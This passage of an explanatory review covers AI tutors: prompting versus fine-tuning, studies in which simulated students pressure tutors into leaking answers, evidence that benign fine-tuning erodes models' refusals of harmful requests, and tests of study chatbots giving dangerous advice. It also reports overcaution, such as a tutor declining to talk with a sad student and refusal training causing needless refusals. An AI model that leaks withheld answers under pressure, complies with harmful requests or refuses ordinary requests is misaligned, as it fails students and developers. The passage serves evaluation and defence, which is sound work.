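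TeachLM's experiments do not settle whether prompts are inadequate for tutoring. Perczel and colleagues compared tutors on six features of conversation, such as how much the student talks and whether the tutor asks about the student's background. Students produced about 30% of the words in lessons with human tutors, but only 5% to 15% with general models. Human tutors averaged 72 words per turn, and most general models averaged 150 to 300. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the student's share and made conversations about 50% longer. But the researchers acknowledge that a model could "ace" these measures with the right prompt, so the fine-tuned model's better scores are not evidence that prompts are inadequate. They did not measure accuracy or whether tutors gave away answers. Two of the three researchers run Polygence, which holds the tutoring data and would gain if such data proved essential.

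*Improving Pedagogical Structure in AI Tutors* (2026), a conference paper on mathematics tutors, compares prompting and fine-tuning more directly. Its abstract reports modest but consistent gains from prompts based on teaching principles, and steadier teaching behaviour from fine-tuning, but gives no figures. If that is right, fine-tuning's advantage is mainly consistency, which the LearnLM team also found lacking in prompted tutors.

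*TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined imitation with rewards to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to teach English as a second language. The model first learned to imitate teachers' replies from 260 real text-chat lessons. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing a suitable kind of response, such as a hint when the student could probably correct the mistake alone. In a blinded study, 50 learners gave it the highest average rating of the tutors they tried, 5.54 out of 7. The lessons came from only two teachers, so the model may have learned their habits along with more general skills.

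### Knowing a subject and teaching it

Training a model to be better at a subject can leave it worse at tutoring. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested 11 open models as tutors for middle-school students who program a virtual robot by joining blocks on a screen. Most of its 17 questions show a student's faulty program and ask for help. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the replies on criteria such as accuracy, brevity and whether the tutor gave a hint instead of a solution, and a person reviewed the scores.

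Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model specialised for coding, scored 52% overall. Qwen3.5, a general model from the same family with 9 billion parameters, scored 79%. The coding model scored 0% for brevity and 18% for formatting because it tended to write long, technical replies better suited to a software developer than to a twelve-year-old. It scored 44% for giving hints, compared with 69% for the general model.

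The result doesn't cleanly separate subject skill from teaching skill, because the coding model was also less accurate, at 53% against 85%. The robot's blocks are written in the prompt in a format that is rare in ordinary code, so coding skill may not have carried over to them. A clearer case is gpt-oss 20B, a general model from OpenAI, which scored 76% for accuracy but only 6% for hinting without solving, even though it was prompted not to give answers away. The 6% is one point out of a possible 16 on eight questions, so the exact percentage means little, but the model was clearly not following that instruction.

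Lane and Kageler also tried a revised prompt with more detailed teaching instructions and more facts about the blocks. It raised the scores of ten of the eleven models by 6.6 to 16.2 percentage points, but the coding model's score fell by 1.5. The gains were mostly in teaching and tone. Accuracy hardly changed, so the prompt did little to correct the models' misunderstandings of the subject. Still, the gains show that better prompts can improve a tutor considerably, contrary to the strongest version of the TeachLM argument.

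Supplying solutions can fill gaps in what the model knows. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) studied programming problems that have several valid solutions. A good tutor should first help the student finish the method they have chosen, even if it is slow, and then introduce a better one. Cen and Sonkar fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 12B on about 640 artificial conversations showing this behaviour. During both training and testing, one version had no solutions in its prompt, while another had three for each problem, ordered from slowest to fastest.

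The first measure was how often the tutor supported the student's own method or gave advice that suited any method. The second was the average score for what the tutor did after the student had finished, with +1 for moving to a faster method, −1 for moving to a slower one and 0 for neither. The table gives the results for students whose reasoning was sound.

| Gemma 4 12B | Supports the student's method | Moves to a better method afterwards |
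|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.507 | 0.343 |
| Fine-tuned without solutions | 0.606 | 0.570 |
| Fine-tuned and tested with solutions | 0.568 | 0.936 |

Both versions learned to offer a better method, but the one with the solutions in its prompt was far more successful because the solutions showed which methods were available. Having the solutions did not clearly help with supporting the student's own method, which depends on recognising what the student is trying to do. When the student's reasoning was flawed, the version with solutions scored slightly higher on this measure, 0.619 against 0.596.

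The test is small, with 30 problems in each of three rounds, and the same model wrote the training replies and judged the results. Still, the results suggest that the tutor learned when to change method from fine-tuning and got the new method from the supplied solutions.

### The EPFL test

None of this shows whether a tutor will withhold a solution when a student insists on it. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested this with 240 GSM8K problems, 60 at each of four difficulty levels. They gave every tutor the correct solution and told it to guide the student without revealing the answer. Each conversation ended when either side stated the answer or when the conversation reached a maximum length. Software searched each message for the answer's digits, and a judge model decided whether the tutor had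 actually disclosed the answer.

The researchers pressured the tutors in several ways. In one, the student sent messages that people had written in advance, ranging from blunt demands and emotional appeals to subtler persuasion. In another, the student was a model trained to press for the answer, which could adapt to the tutor's replies. For comparison, the researchers used an ordinary simulated student, which was also instructed to get the answer out of the tutor but mostly cooperated and worked on the problem.

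The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor gave the answer, without the added defences that the study also tried.

| Tutor | Ordinary simulated student | Hand-written pressure | Student trained to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 75% | 82% |
| TutorRL-7B | 17% | 75% | 83% |
| MathDial-SFT | 40% | 67% | 70% |
| SocraticLM | 34% | 64% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 40% | 34% |
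| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 46% | 70% |

TutorRL gave away the answer about as often as Qwen2.5-7B, the general model it is based on. Under hand-written pressure, however, TutorRL took an average of 7.8 turns to give the answer in the conversations where it did so, compared with 5.5 for Qwen. TutorRL might therefore be better for a student who gives up easily, though a student who keeps pressing can get the answer from either model.

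Under pressure, the models trained by imitation did slightly better than TutorRL, but they did much worse when the student didn't press for the answer. SocraticLM revealed the answer soonest, after little more than two turns. MathDial-SFT leaked the answer in 40% of conversations with the ordinary student, compared with the 4% that Macina and colleagues reported for one of their models in 2023. The two tests used different students and measures, and possibly different underlying models, so the gap cannot be attributed to any single cause. It does show that a leakage rate measured with one simulated student is a poor guide to the rate with another.

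Larger models were not reliably better at withholding the answer. Qwen2.5-72B, about ten times the size of Qwen2.5-7B, gave it away in 80% of conversations with the trained student. The larger models handled blunt demands better. Qwen2.5-32B gave the answer in 6% of conversations with blunt demands, but in 46% across all kinds of hand-written pressure. A developer who tests a tutor by typing "just tell me the answer" a few times could easily miss most of its failures.

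GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, leaked the answer much less often. Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the trained student and found leaks in 4.58% of what they call responses. They are probably counting conversations, since 4.58% matches 11 out of 240. With so few leaks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. If thirty students each had one such conversation, a 4.58% rate would mean about a 75% chance that at least one got the answer and could pass it on to the others.

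Some of GPT-5's hints also made the answer obvious. In one conversation, it told the student that the answer was a whole number between 9 and 11, which leaves only 10. The researchers did not count this as a leak because the tutor never stated the answer. A stricter definition would raise GPT-5's leak rate by an unknown amount.

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may do even better. The smaller models matter because schools can run them themselves, and for most of these models, a rule in the system prompt did little to stop a determined student from getting the answer.

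### Why cooperative students make tutors look reliable

With the ordinary simulated student, many conversations did little to test whether the tutor would withhold the answer, because they ended when the student worked it out from the tutor's hints. This happened in 66% of TutorRL's conversations. TutorRL gave away the answer in another 17%, or about half of the remaining 34%.

The same calculation gives 36% for Qwen2.5-7B ($0.14/0.39$) and 16% for Qwen2.5-32B ($0.04/0.25$). These figures are rough, and the unsolved problems were probably harder than the rest, but the figures cover the conversations in which a rule against giving answers is most likely to matter. A tutor looks more reliable when the simulated student is capable, because that student needs less help.

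Training has a related weakness because TutorRL learned from conversations with a student model that was trying to solve the problem. Its reward favoured withholding the answer in those conversations but did not directly constrain its replies to a student who refused to work. When a student demands the answer for the fifth time, the model may not give the kind of hints that passed the judge during training.

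Simulated students also write more than real ones. Perczel and colleagues found that people talking to a GPT-4 tutor wrote about 26 words per turn and contributed 10.5% of the conversation, while a general model playing the student wrote 66 words per turn and contributed 22.2%. Such a student gives the tutor more to respond to than many real students would. Fine-tuning the simulated student on messages from real Polygence students brought it closer to human behaviour, but those students had chosen to take part in long research projects and were probably unusually motivated.

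Even the ranking of tutors can change. With the ordinary student, Qwen2.5-32B looked safer than Llama-3.1-8B, with leaks in 4% of conversations against 10%. With the trained student, it leaked about twice as often as Llama. Let $s$ be the share of conversations in which the student presses as hard as that model did. The leakage rates are then

$$0.04(1-s) + 0.70s \quad\text{for Qwen,}\qquad 0.10(1-s) + 0.34s \quad\text{for Llama.}$$

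The two are equal when $s$ is about 0.14. Qwen is the better choice if fewer than one conversation in seven is like this, and Llama if more are. A developer therefore needs to know about the students as well as the tutor, and a test with only cooperative students does not show that the choice depends on $s$.

Nobody has measured $s$ in a real class. Students do ask for answers. In Turkey, their most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and Kapoor and colleagues' students pressed the solution button on almost a third of problems. But many students would give up or open another chatbot well before they had pressed for eight turns, so a leakage rate of 75% would be a poor forecast for an ordinary class. The EPFL figures are closer to what a developer should expect from the most persistent students.

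### Something to teach from and something to leak

The EPFL researchers gave the tutors the solutions so that they could guide students properly. MathDial, MUSE and the Turkish trial support this choice, because in each the supplied solutions made the tutor more accurate or better informed. But the solution is then in the same input as the student's demands, and only the model's tendency to follow the developer's rule keeps it out of the reply.

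How much risk supplying the solution adds depends on whether the model could have solved the problem anyway. Let $a$ be the share of problems it can solve without help. On those problems, the model can disclose a correct answer even if the developer leaves the solution out. Supplying the solution makes a correct answer available on the remaining $1-a$, which is also where it improves accuracy most.

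Qwen2.5-7B solves about 87% of GSM8K problems, so withholding the solutions would keep only about 13% of the answers from it. GPT-4 got 51% of the Turkish problems right when asked for the answer, so the teachers' solutions gave it new answers to leak on about half of them, and the accuracy gain was correspondingly large. As models improve, supplying the solution adds less accuracy and less risk. A leading model of late 2026 can solve almost any school exercise, so withholding the solution does little to prevent it from revealing the answer.

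This is only a rough guide, because the EPFL test had no group of tutors without the solution, and repeating a number from the prompt may be easier for a model than working one out mid-conversation. A developer can also supply less than the full solution, such as the student's likely mistake or just the next step. The tutor then has less to copy, but it may be unable to judge a student who takes a different route. Liu, Huang and colleagues left the step-by-step guiding questions out of SocraticLM's training prompts for a different reason. They feared the model would learn to copy from the prompt instead of learning to teach.

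A tutor can also give away the answer while helping. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-7B eventually wrote a complete working program in 76% of conversations with the ordinary simulated student, about the same share as under hand-written pressure (75%). It often began with guiding questions, moved on to an outline and fragments of code, and finally joined them together, so no message before the last had to look like a serious lapse. CS50's staff had noticed something similar when the Duck followed a hint with detailed next steps.

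Even feedback on a student's own attempt can reveal the answer. If a tutor truthfully says whether each guess on a four-option question is right, three wrong guesses are enough to identify the correct option. The tutor could prevent this by refusing to say, but that would also deny an honest student the feedback that makes a tutor useful.

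## How harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals

Fine-tuning a model to tutor changes the same weights that make it refuse harmful requests. The provider's safety training often survives only in part, even when the developer trains only on algebra dialogues that don't contradict it.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses a school chatbot as one example of this problem. A developer fine-tunes a safe model to help high-school students, trusts the original safety training and takes no further precautions. The chatbot may then produce harmful content unrelated to its lessons.

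### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Some of their experiments used deliberately harmful training data, but the ones relevant to tutors used ordinary datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions and answers about images.

After fine-tuning the models for one pass through each dataset, the team gave them 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5.

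| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless instruction-following dataset, Llama-2 went from one harmful reply to about 53. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not always.

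### Newer models

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and several sizes of Qwen3. For most versions they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

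How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of training data. Among the seven main models, each trained three times per dataset with LoRA, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. Llama 3.1 complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training and 34% to 59% after training on the programming instructions. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, mostly changed compliance by no more than a few percentage points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

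Other results are less reassuring for a developer who trains only on mathematics. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same Llama 3.1 model after LoRA training on GSM8K. Different training settings or tests could explain the disagreement. Small amounts of general data can also do great damage when training changes all the weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama 3's rate of harmful replies to 75.4%.

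Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in one language without a detectable change in another, so a school that tests a model only in English can miss the damage. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean replies to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, but there was no detectable change in English. Leaving Korean out of the training data made no detectable difference to the Korean result.

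### Fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues

*CoDAE* (Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the case of a tutor. The team started with real conversations between students and a GPT-4 tutor, mostly about economics, biology and mathematics. Another model rewrote them so that the tutor guided the student without giving the answer. The team then used LoRA to fine-tune four open models on the resulting 2,901 dialogues, and tested the models on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests.

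Fine-tuning changed the refusal rates of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 by no more than one percentage point. InternLM3 refused 94% of the time both before training and after training on the basic dialogues. But three other versions of it, trained with extra dialogues in which students were stuck, threatened the tutor, or both, refused only 67% to 74% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 67%, in the version trained on the extra dialogues with threats but not those with stuck students. Training a tutor to resist pressure over homework evidently does not ensure that it will refuse other requests it should turn down.

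These figures are rough. The judge model also decided whether each reply had disclosed "the correct answer", a criterion poorly suited to harmful requests. Cao and colleagues found that repeating the same training with a different random seed could change compliance by as much as 26 points, so InternLM3's drop might not recur.

A model can keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning and still become a worse tutor. After training on all the extra dialogues, one of the Llama versions still refused 97% of the harmful requests, but it gave away the answer to students in 51% of its tutoring replies, up from 19% before training.

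Some developers may want to train on textbooks as well as dialogues. *SafeCOMM* (2025) tested something similar with telecoms text. Two models further pretrained on such text, without safety training afterwards, gave harmful replies to roughly three quarters of the requests in one test.

### Why refusals are fragile

A common explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues. The training teaches a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with words such as "I can't help with that". The model writes one token at a time, so once it has begun to refuse, it tends to continue refusing. If it begins to answer instead, there is much less to stop it from finishing.

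In most instruction datasets, every example response starts helping with the request immediately. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the model more likely to begin its responses this way and less likely to refuse. The examples include no requests that the model should decline, so nothing in the training counteracts this change.

Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with an answer 1% of the time. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of an answer by 20, they go from 1:99 to 20:99, and the model answers about 17% of harmful requests. If it multiplies them by 100, the model answers about half. The same change would hardly be noticeable on a homework question, which the model was going to answer anyway.

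Qi and colleagues had suggested another possibility, that the model forgets which requests are harmful. Cao and colleagues tested this by looking inside the models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activations, and then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the two kinds of request were with

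$$d' = \frac{\text{difference between the two average scores}}{\text{pooled standard deviation of the scores}}$$

and divided the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original's. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the requests as well as before.

At the last token of the request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the reply, where the model computes the reply's first word, the median ratio was 0.38 in versions with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others. The models still detected that a request was harmful, but this had less effect at the point where the reply begins.

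This fits the first-token explanation well, but it does not show that the change before the reply causes the loss of refusals. On requests from other sources, the probe was less accurate and lost some of its separation even at the end of the request. *DataShield* (2026) similarly concludes that harmless fine-tuning makes the model more compliant in general while leaving its perception of harm intact.

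The fact that a dataset answers every question does not fully explain why it weakens refusals, since GSM8K does the same and mostly did little harm in the tests by Cao and colleagues. One possible reason is that a worked sum looks unlike a reply to a request for dangerous instructions, so the model learns a narrower habit. How unfamiliar the answers are to the model also seems to matter. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) replaced only the answers in Alpaca and Dolly, using ones written by the model they were about to train. Training on these did far less damage than training on the original answers.

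Fine-tuning's effect on refusals depends on the direction of the weight change, not only its size. When Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced their fine-tuning update with random changes of the same size, they detected no rise in flagged Korean replies.

### When a safety prompt backfires

A developer might try to protect a tutor by putting safety instructions in the system prompt of every training example. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that this can make matters worse. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K with and without Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful "while being safe". They then tested each version on 400 direct harmful requests, with and without the same prompt. Like Qi and colleagues, they counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top harmfulness score.

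| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful replies | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |

The model was safest when the safety prompt was left out of fine-tuning but added in use, though its accuracy was about three points lower. It was least safe when the prompt was included in both. Before fine-tuning, the model with the safety prompt had given no harmful replies on this test.

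A likely explanation is that training changes the prompt's effect. If the model answers thousands of mathematics problems that follow the words "while being safe", it learns that those words precede an answer. The words keep more of their original effect if they are left out of training. The Google team behind LearnLM had noticed a related problem, in which vague teaching prompts taught the model to ignore its instructions. Lyu and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their method works.

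GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Its rate of harmful responses was 27% when the safety prompt was present in both training and use, and 4.5% when it was present only in use. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing. This made the comparison fair, but it may have made the damage look worse than it would be in a product that adds a safety prompt after fine-tuning.

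A developer training a tutor could keep the teaching instructions in the system prompt during fine-tuning, since LearnLM's training depended on them, and add the safety lines only when the tutor is in use. Lyu and colleagues did something close to this with ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations that has its own system prompt. With the safety prompt added only in use, 1.5% of replies were harmful, compared with 3.75% when it was also in training. These are small rates on an old model, so the method needs testing on any new one.

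### Adding refusals to the training data

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests with suitable refusals to the fine-tuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarises earlier research in which a model fine-tuned on data containing about 5% refusals responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data has had mixed results for models that already had safety training. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples did not help further: the rate was 22.1%, still far above the original 5.5%. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 safety examples to GSM8K, Llama-2's harmful rate fell from 11% to 0.25% with no safety prompt in training or use.

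Those safety examples closely resembled the test, since both were mostly short, direct requests. The team therefore wrote 100 requests that began like a GSM8K word problem and ended by asking for something harmful. The original model complied with 4% of these. After training on GSM8K it complied with 22%, and the safety examples reduced that only to 14%. When the developer instead added the safety prompt after training, the rate was 5%, or 4% if the safety examples were also used. Students often send a tutor word problems, so a tutor is particularly exposed to requests in this form.

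Training on refusal examples can also make a tutor refuse too much. A history tutor that won't discuss a massacre is of little use to the class, even if its safety score looks good. In *DataRx* (2026), models trained on GSM8K with more safety examples generally gave fewer harmful replies but refused harmless requests more often. The choice of examples also mattered, and a small number of well-chosen ones could provide much of the benefit.

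### Limiting what training can change

Developers can also restrict the training itself. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to do this. In both, training minimises the loss on the new task, $L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$, subject to one of these limits:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert \le \delta.$$

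The left limit keeps the loss on a set of safety examples below $\varepsilon$, and the right one keeps the weights $\theta$ within a distance $\delta$ of the original weights $\theta_0$.

Nikkumbh and colleagues used SafeGrad, which removes the part of each training step that works against a set of safety examples, in this case 47 of the model's own refusals. The share of flagged Korean replies rose by 4.4 points instead of 12.7, and they detected no increase in refusals of harmless English requests. Adding five copies of the same refusals to the training data kept the rise in flagged Korean replies even smaller, but the model then refused more harmless requests. *RefusalGuard* also preserved safety better than ordinary LoRA on GSM8K by limiting how training could change the model's internal representations.

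LoRA mildly restricts how fine-tuning can change a model. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the same instruction datasets with both methods and found that it complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. LoRA is therefore a better choice than changing all the weights, but it does not preserve refusals by itself.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a limit on the average safety loss can also hide failures. If fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of 90 prompts and raises it by 0.9 on each of another 10, the average stays the same, but the model has become less safe on a tenth of the prompts.

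### Reinforcement learning as a gentler method

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning weakens refusals less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied models trained on mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right. Across their comparisons, the rate of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

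They also offer a theoretical reason. If $p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)$ is the original probability of a type of reply $r$ to a request $x$, ideal training of this kind changes it to

$$p^*(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $g_x(r)$ is the chance that the reply earns the reward, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A harmful request has no correct mathematical answer, so no reply to it earns the reward. The exponential is then the same for every $r$ and cancels out, which leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

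Real training only approximates this ideal, because the formula treats each request separately while a model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on mathematics can therefore still affect how the model responds to a harmful request.

The results are also less clear-cut than the averages suggest, because several of the models had high harmful rates before training and so had little safety to lose. The most relevant comparison for a tutor starts with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which already had safety training. After reinforcement learning, its harmful rate on the largest test, with 1,000 prompts, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, more than chance would usually produce. On the four smaller tests it hardly changed. Two models that other groups had made from it by supervised fine-tuning scored 27.5% and 50.3% on the largest test, but they had also been trained on different data. Reinforcement learning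 probably weakens refusals less than supervised fine-tuning does, but it can still weaken them. The reward for TutorRL, the open tutoring model from the previous section, also included a judge's opinion of its teaching, so the argument about checkable answers applies only partly to it.

### Retesting the finished model

A fine-tuned model still needs a new safety test after any of these remedies, and a single test can easily mislead. Fraser and colleagues examined 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models. Harmfulness rose in every combination of model and dataset, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, the same training recipe produced models that complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. Results also differed between repeated tests of the same model, because it draws its tokens at random. A developer therefore has to repeatedly test the version that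 students will use, and can't rely on a result from an earlier training run.

The measured rate of harmful replies can depend heavily on the test. One of the models that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, gave harmful replies to 0.26% of requests on AdvBench, a widely used test, and to 11% on the researchers' own test. The result can also depend on the system prompt. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) warns that a repaired model can pass under one system prompt template and fail under another.

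Automatic judges make mistakes. In the study by Nikkumbh and colleagues, three native Korean speakers from outside the team confirmed that the fine-tuned model had become less safe, but by only about 40% to 75% as much as the classifier had reported. The classifier also flagged more of the model's replies to harmless Korean questions, so it may have been reacting partly to a change in style. Fine-tuned models also sometimes produce incoherent text, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that this makes safety scores unreliable. It is worth having people read a sample of the replies in every language the students use.

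### What a fine-tuned tutor inherits

A developer can reasonably expect a fine-tuned tutor to keep much of the original model's ability to recognise harmful requests. That is probably why training on a few dozen refusals can restore so much of the lost refusal behaviour. LoRA, narrow training on mathematics, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers each have a fair chance of leaving refusals nearly unchanged.

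The developer cannot assume that the provider's published safety results still apply after fine-tuning, even if every training example is harmless. Screening the data for harmful content does not remove ordinary answers that weaken the model's refusals. Filters such as DataShield instead look for harmless examples that push a model towards general compliance, but the developer still has to test the fine-tuned model.

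Most of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 may be more robust, but a developer would need to test that on the fine-tuned version. Tutors built only with a system prompt, like the original CS50 Duck, avoid this problem because their weights never change.

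## Harmful requests put to study tools

In May 2025, Forbes reported that homework chatbots had given its testers dangerous dieting advice and instructions for making an illegal drug. One of the chatbots was SchoolGPT, from the study-app company Knowunity. Grace (2025) summarises the investigation and the company's reply in *AI and Kids*. Benedict Kurz, Knowunity's chief executive, thanked Forbes and said the company was "already at work to exclude" the responses. After the company made changes, SchoolGPT no longer gave them.

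This shows that Knowunity fixed the failures Forbes found. It is weak evidence about similar requests that Forbes did not try, because a developer can block particular answers without changing how the model handles other requests.

A much larger test followed in October 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, covers more than 4,000 prompts, which testers sent before and after OpenAI launched the teenage version of ChatGPT that includes study mode. Common Sense Media reviews technology for families. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some did worse after the launch. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

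The test's most serious finding was that the alerts OpenAI promises parents when a chat becomes dangerous often failed to arrive. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two in 450 is not the system's success rate, since some of those prompts may not have called for an alert, but the missing alerts after explicit statements are harder to excuse. A missing alert does not mean that ChatGPT also gave a harmful reply, and the rating covers the whole product, not just study mode.

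For *I Tried AI Chatbots for Students*, the radio reporter Krigsman put questions related to suicide to Khanmigo, Google's Gemini for students and the study version of ChatGPT. Khanmigo answered none of them, while the other two sometimes gave information that could help someone harm themselves. But when the reporter said only that they felt sad and lonely, Khanmigo again would not discuss it and kept telling them to speak to a trusted adult. The other two suggested professional help and also offered to talk. A few conversations can't show how often any of this happens, or whether Khanmigo's model, prompt or filters caused the difference.

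### Why a tutoring role leaves the knowledge in place

A system prompt does not change a model's weights, so a model prompted to act as a chemistry tutor still has all its chemistry knowledge, including parts that no school would teach. Fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues is not designed to remove that knowledge either, and it can make the model less likely to refuse requests for it.

Study mode launched as a prompt for the models behind ordinary ChatGPT. A week later, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) described how a watchdog group's researchers had posed as teenagers and obtained dangerous advice on these subjects from ordinary ChatGPT. Study mode's instruction to ask guiding questions gives little reason to expect a different result.

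The usual tutoring rules are not designed to block harmful requests. A rule that limits the tutor to chemistry does not exclude questions about making drugs, since those are chemistry questions. A hints-only rule may stop the model from writing out a complete dangerous procedure at once, but a tutor that guides a student through the procedure in small steps and corrects mistakes is hardly safer.

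Ordinary lessons also raise questions that resemble harmful requests. A history class may need to read propaganda to understand how it worked, and a biology class may study how a virus enters a cell. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, give examples of requests that a school chatbot should answer even though they contain alarming words. These include questions about what potassium nitrate does in fertiliser and how "killer T cells" attack infected cells, and a request for a passage in a war novel in which a character tries to justify his crimes. The same facts can be harmless in a general explanation and dangerous in a set of instructions, so a list of forbidden subjects would block much of the curriculum and still miss some harmful requests.

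### SafeTutors: harm from the teaching itself

In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) count a tutor's reply as harmful if it undermines learning, so their safety test has little to do with dangerous content. In their example, a student working on $3x+5=20$ asks whether $x=2$. The tutor replies that $x=5$ and shows the full working. The reply is correct and clear, but it leaves the student nothing to do. A better tutor would ask the student to substitute 2 for $x$ and check whether the equation holds.

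The benchmark divides such harm into 11 dimensions, including discouraging students from checking their own work, encouraging them to accept claims without evidence, and giving misleading scientific explanations. The team took problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry and had a model add a message, such as a demand for a shortcut, meant to provoke a particular failure in the tutor. This produced 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer dialogues of five to eight turns, in which the student's messages gradually become more manipulative. Three models judged the replies by majority vote.

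All 11 models did badly. Ten were open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Larger models were not reliably safer. On single questions, the largest Qwen2.5 model had a lower harm rate than the smallest in 17 of 33 combinations of subject and dimension, a higher rate in 14 and the same rate in two. GPT-5-mini did much better than the open models on several dimensions when answering single questions, but lost most of that advantage in the dialogues.

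In the study, "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% of single replies to 77.8% of dialogues. This is only one of the 11 dimensions of harm, and it covers problems in the student's relationship with the tutor, such as trusting it too much or becoming dependent on it. Averaged over all the dimensions, harm rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics.

Longer dialogues also give a tutor more chances to fail. The published rates treat each dialogue as one case. If the judges condemned a dialogue for a single bad reply, and every reply had an independent 17.7% chance of being bad, the share of six-reply dialogues with a failure would be

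$$1 - (1-0.177)^6 \approx 69\%.$$

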